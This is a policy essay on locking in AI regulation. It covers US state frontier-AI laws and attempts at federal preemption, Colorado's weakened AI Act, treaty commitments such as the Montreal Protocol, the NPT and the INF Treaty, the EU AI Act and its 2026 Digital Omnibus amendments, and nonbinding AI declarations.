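Opponents of state AI laws reasonably argue that, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, including for people who can't vote in that state. Fifty different sets of rules would also burden small companies more than large ones.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote to senators in support on behalf of hundreds of businesses. On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because two Republican senators had nearly agreed on a five-year version the day before, and many others abandoned the idea only when the deal collapsed. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach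 a ban to the annual defence bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant can discourage legislators from passing one. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

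Copying California may have given New York's law some protection against preemption. Before the signing, MultiState (2025) suggested that two matching laws would be harder to preempt, presumably because they weaken the complaint about conflicting rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. However, when states match each other's laws, each tends to adopt the weakest version that another has already accepted.

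The three-year preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have covered only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call notes that the draft didn't explain how this differed from preemption. The draft was in some respects stricter than the laws it would have replaced, since developers could have owed up to $1 million for each day of a violation. General laws like the ones California is using against OpenAI would probably have survived, because they don't specifically regulate AI development.

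A sunset clause usually threatens the regulator, but here the three-year limit would have ended the ban on state regulation unless Congress voted to renew it, so the states would have gained from gridlock. On Callander's account, though, the industry would have been much larger by the time the states regained their powers. By mid-September 2026, House committees had passed 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the whole chamber (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

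### Colorado's act before it took effect

Colorado's law was weakened more than California's or New York's, without any federal preemption. The state's AI Act, signed in May 2024, covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those businesses also had to assess the risks. Governor Jared Polis voiced misgivings when he signed the act and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

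That gap gave opponents time. In August 2025, after talks on a compromise failed, legislators postponed the act to the end of June 2026. In the spring of 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027 and drops the general duty of care and the risk assessments. The new law mostly requires businesses to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them, and to explain a refusal and offer a human review.

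The original act was law for two years but never applied to anyone. No company had paid to comply, so none had a reason to defend the law against competitors that hadn't, and nobody could point to a person it had helped. Some critics had good reasons to want changes, including small businesses that bought AI tools they had no way to examine. But because of the long delay, legislators rewrote the law without any evidence of how it worked. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and within weeks outsiders were using a published plan to challenge a release. The RAISE Act will take effect just over a year after it was signed, and the most important rewriting was done in the first three months.

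### Whether disclosure becomes a ceiling

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that a weak federal law could do as much harm as none. They were responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had opposed the ten-year ban and called for a national transparency standard. They feared that Congress would require some disclosures and then forbid states to require more. They cite facial recognition as a precedent. When campaigners wanted to ban police use, Washington State instead passed a Microsoft-backed law with optional audits. They also point out that OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months after Altman's 2023 testimony in favour of regulation.

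Colorado fits this warning, since disclosure is most of what survived there, and so does the June draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling". But the warning holds only if stronger rules would have passed had disclosure not been on offer. In California, Newsom had already vetoed stronger rules in SB 1047 before SB 53 became a transparency bill. Without SB 53, California would most likely have had no frontier law in 2026.

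Disclosure hasn't satisfied legislators since then either. California's attorney general wants speed limits, and the main federal bills now propose powers to block a model. Nothing in SB 53 or the RAISE Act stops the same legislature from going further, although SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk. A reporting duty becomes a ceiling when a higher level of government also preempts stricter rules from lower levels, as Congress has been considering. Congress could address much of the complaint about conflicting rules by letting one report satisfy every state, while leaving states free to ask further questions and act on the answers.

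## Treaties and European Union law as commitments

Congress can override the AI laws of California and New York, but no legislature has authority over Congress. One Congress also can't bind the next, so a government that wants its AI rules to last may promise other countries to keep them.

If a country later retreats from a rule it accepted by treaty, the other parties can protest, retaliate or refuse new deals. Most treaties require notice before a party leaves, which gives the rule's supporters at home time to organise. By then, companies and officials may have worked for years under the domestic laws that carry out the treaty. But a country that gives proper notice leaves lawfully, so the other parties can't impose the treaty's penalties for breaking its rules.

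### Governments that bind their successors

Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, proposes that a government will let foreign judges overrule it, as European governments did in the European Convention on Human Rights, when it fears its successors more than it fears the judges. New democracies should therefore want a binding court most, because fascists or communists might take power there, while old democracies would give up control and gain little security in return.

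The negotiations of 1949 and 1950 fit this theory. Governments had to decide whether every member must accept the court's authority and whether individuals could always bring cases against their own state. All six new democracies, including France, Italy and West Germany, wanted both. Of the seven long-established democracies, only Belgium did, and it changed its mind late in the talks. Britain, the Netherlands and most of Scandinavia resisted, as did Greece and Turkey, whose democracies were unstable. Other explanations fit less well. Having colonies, for example, does not explain the split, because France, Belgium, Britain and the Netherlands all had them, and only the first two supported a binding court.

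This evidence comes from one treaty and 15 governments. Simmons's *Why Commit?* found little evidence of the same motive across six United Nations human rights treaties, though the theory still seemed persuasive for Europe. The convention also could not bind a government that was willing to leave. Army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, and their regime renounced the convention in 1969, when other members were about to suspend the country. Greece rejoined only after the regime fell in 1974.

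If Moravcsik is right, the strongest supporters of a binding AI treaty will be governments that favour strict rules and expect to lose power to opponents of those rules. In the United States, such a government would struggle to find the votes, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. The incoming Democratic majority would need at least 11 Republicans, as well as a willing president.

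### The price of leaving

Countries seldom leave treaties. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one country left a multilateral treaty while others stayed, against 74,255 ratifications. That is less than 1%, but it doesn't show that treaties restrain countries, since a country can break a treaty's rules without leaving it.

To estimate the penalty for leaving a treaty, Schmidt compared how often other countries ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left. Over the next seven years, the treaty's remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer such agreements than they otherwise would have. Countries outside the treaty did not react similarly. Leaving a security or economic treaty also damaged cooperation on other subjects, while leaving an environmental or human rights treaty did not. An AI treaty would probably count as a security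 or economic treaty, but an 8% drop in ratifications would hardly stop a government that thought it was losing a race for a decisive technology.

A treaty organisation can often survive one member's departure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that one in six withdrawals from an international organisation is followed by the organisation's death. They argue that a single exit is rarely the cause, because the remaining members adapt, but that several exits can take away too much money and leadership for the organisation to survive.

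How a country approves an agreement may also affect how long it lasts. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 American agreements made between 1982 and 2012 and found that those approved by two-thirds of the Senate lasted longer than comparable ones approved by simple majorities in both houses. Nyarko attributes the difference to how politically difficult it is to win the Senate's consent. Barbara Koremenos replied that the study leaves out how long each agreement was meant to last, and that a fixed term can make a promise more credible. Presidents may also save the Senate procedure for promises they already intend to keep, which is the same selection problem that affected the studies of insulated agencies.

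A US president can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate's consent, even if the Senate approved the treaty. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and the Supreme Court threw out a challenge in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). A treaty can therefore be easier to end than a statute. A treaty would best protect an AI regulator if Congress also wrote its requirements into domestic law, which would stay in force after a president withdrew.

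### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of research on treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that they went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their goals, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments won diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences afterwards.

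Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This suggests that an AI treaty that started with reporting duties and relied on embarrassment to secure compliance would probably not work well. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to work better, possibly because countries at large conferences weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

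The studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or the date it took legal effect. If legal force were the main cause of these effects, one would expect the opposite. But the review is a poor test of lock-in. A treaty that stops a later government from weakening a rule produces no visible change, so a study that measures improvement would count it as a failure. An average over a whole policy area can also hide individual successes, and the environmental group includes one of the best known.

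### Three treaties compared

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Members may not trade these chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so a country that stays out or leaves loses suppliers and customers. The original text required rich countries only to halve their CFC production. But members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind every member within months, without new ratification. In 1990 they voted to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

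That voting power is standing power at the international level, and members used it to make the rules stricter. But conditions were unusually good, because a few large companies made most CFCs and some of them expected to profit from selling substitutes. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that each country must ratify. A U.S. federal appeals court also limited the members' power in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), holding that their later decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were political commitments, not law it could enforce.

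The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea used this clause after inspectors found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium in 1992. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended the move one day before it was due to take effect. It then left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

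The inspectors had given other governments more than a decade's warning, but they had no power to stop the programme. They also missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, run partly at a site they visited regularly, and discovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, but it binds only the countries that accept it. A government can also obstruct inspectors without leaving the treaty, as Iran did in July 2025, when it suspended cooperation with the IAEA by an ordinary law after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. AI would be harder to inspect than uranium in at least one respect, because a company can copy a trained model without any material going missing.

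In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each side inspected the other until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. President Trump gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019 without a vote in the Senate, which had approved the treaty by 93 to 5. The American military tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after the treaty ended. Trump's administration also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. An AI treaty between two leading countries would be open to the same complaint once a third caught up.

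| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly all countries | Nearly all countries | Two sides |
| Main penalty for staying out or leaving | No trade in the chemicals with members | Less access to nuclear supplies, and possible UN sanctions | The other side may rearm |
| How others detect cheating | National reports and air measurements | International inspectors | Each other's inspectors, until 2001 |
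| How rules become stricter | Vote of the members | Each country's consent | Both sides' consent |
| Notice to leave | One year | Three months | Six months |

The ozone treaty has lasted best partly because leaving it would hurt a country's own industry. Countries that control the supply of advanced AI chips could try to create a similar incentive by selling them only to members of an AI treaty. The incentive would weaken as countries outside the treaty learned to make their own chips.

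### Trade agreements that protect developers

Treaties can also entrench limits on regulators. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each government to demand the source code of software owned by another member's companies, or the algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software there. A regulator may still require the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". That exception would probably cover an inquiry into an accident, but it is much less certain that it would cover a Canadian rule requiring every frontier developer to hand over its code before release. It is also unclear whether a model's parameters count as source code.

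Software companies have a fair case for such clauses, since some governments have demanded code to pass it to local competitors. But the clause protects only foreign owners, so it restrains Canada and Mexico from inspecting American developers while leaving the United States free to inspect its own. In 2023 the US government stopped supporting similar language in talks at the World Trade Organization because it wanted room to regulate technology companies, but the clause it had already agreed with its neighbours stayed in force. On Hoffman's evidence, trade agreements are the kind of treaty most likely to work, so this protection for developers may hold up better than any new treaty that restrains them.

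### The EU AI Act

European Union law binds its 27 members more tightly than any of these treaties. The AI Act applies directly in every member state and overrides national laws that conflict with it. A government that comes to dislike the Act can't repeal it or withdraw from it without leaving the EU, which normally requires two years' notice. Even then, the country's developers would have to comply with the Act to sell in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article that covers anyone placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

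Only the European Commission can propose a change to the Act. The European Parliament must then agree, along with at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. These requirements protect the law from a single hostile government, but not from a shift of opinion across Europe.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict it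 or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

No AI statute in force in the United States gives a regulator comparable powers. But the AI Office is part of the Commission and not legally independent of it. The Commission also wants a European AI industry to succeed, which gives it a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Its leaders could decide to enforce the rules gently without any government having to amend them. Either Parliament or the national governments, acting alone, can also revoke the Commission's authority to change the compute threshold.

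### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. President Trump had also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed on November 19.

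Parliament approved an amended version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. National governments agreed two weeks later. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that Marilena Raouna, a deputy minister of Cyprus, said the law would support legal certainty, innovation and growth while protecting fundamental values. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

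The table compares the original Act with the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Subject | AI Act as passed in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Rules apply from August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | Rules apply from August 2027 | August 2028 |
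| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must try to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development |
| AI in machinery | Covered directly by the Act | Commission must add matching rules to machinery law by August 2028 |
| AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities they needed. Both problems were real, and companies can't easily comply with a rule when nobody has explained how. But the committees that write the standards include experts from those companies, so making the law wait for standards gives industry a way to delay it. The EU moved the date, whereas Congress dealt with this risk in its hazardous-waste law by making a strict default apply if the rules were late.

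The delay also exempts more systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. If one unit of a model is on sale in time, the company can keep selling identical units afterwards. The exempt systems resemble the 62,000 chemicals that the EPA inherited. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

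Other parts of the Omnibus strengthened the law. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a developer, or another company in the same group, builds on the developer's own general-purpose model. It also oversees AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For all of these, it can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily revenue until the company cooperates. It is also a little harder for the office to quietly leave the law unenforced, because when a national authority reports a suspected breach, the office must say within four months whether it will act, and give its reasons if it won't.

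The commitment on funding is weaker. Under the new text, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", but only within the EU's ordinary budget process. The office can recover the cost of dealing with a violation from the company responsible, but it first needs enough staff to discover the violation.

The companies had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, but they didn't get it. Those rules had applied for almost a year, and most leading developers had signed a code of practice explaining how they would comply. The high-risk rules, like Colorado's original act, had never applied to anyone. This supports the advice to bring a law into force quickly. But European governments may instead have delayed the high-risk rules because they would have applied to their own voters' employers, including carmakers, banks and machine builders in every member state, whereas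 most companies that train frontier models are American.

The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and less than eight months to amend it, which should worry supporters of entrenchment. The EU's many legislative hurdles kept the Act from being repealed, but they offered little protection once the Commission itself wanted a delay.

### The declarations of 2026

Governments have made several other promises about AI, most of them not legally binding, as part of a longer trend. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties and other formal ones.

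The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect and binds only those that ratify it, so the United States, Britain and the EU did not commit to its rules by signing on the first day. It requires members to limit the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it largely leaves out national security and lets each member decide how to apply its principles to private companies. It has no international inspectors, and Hoffman's findings give little reason to expect much from a treaty without enforcement.

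The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, is not binding. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

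Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General can't require them to. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain will promote the compact while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027, as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). So far the compact is a plan for negotiations, with no agreed text or members. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI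 law. If the talks take a long time, Britain's regulators will wait longer for powers that Parliament could give them now.

Nonbinding promises can still make it easier to adopt binding law later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and many of them did. California turned a similar promise into a legal duty the next year. By then the largest developers had written such plans, which made the duty easier to accept. A promise of outside testing could become law in the same way, but a legislature would still have to enact it.
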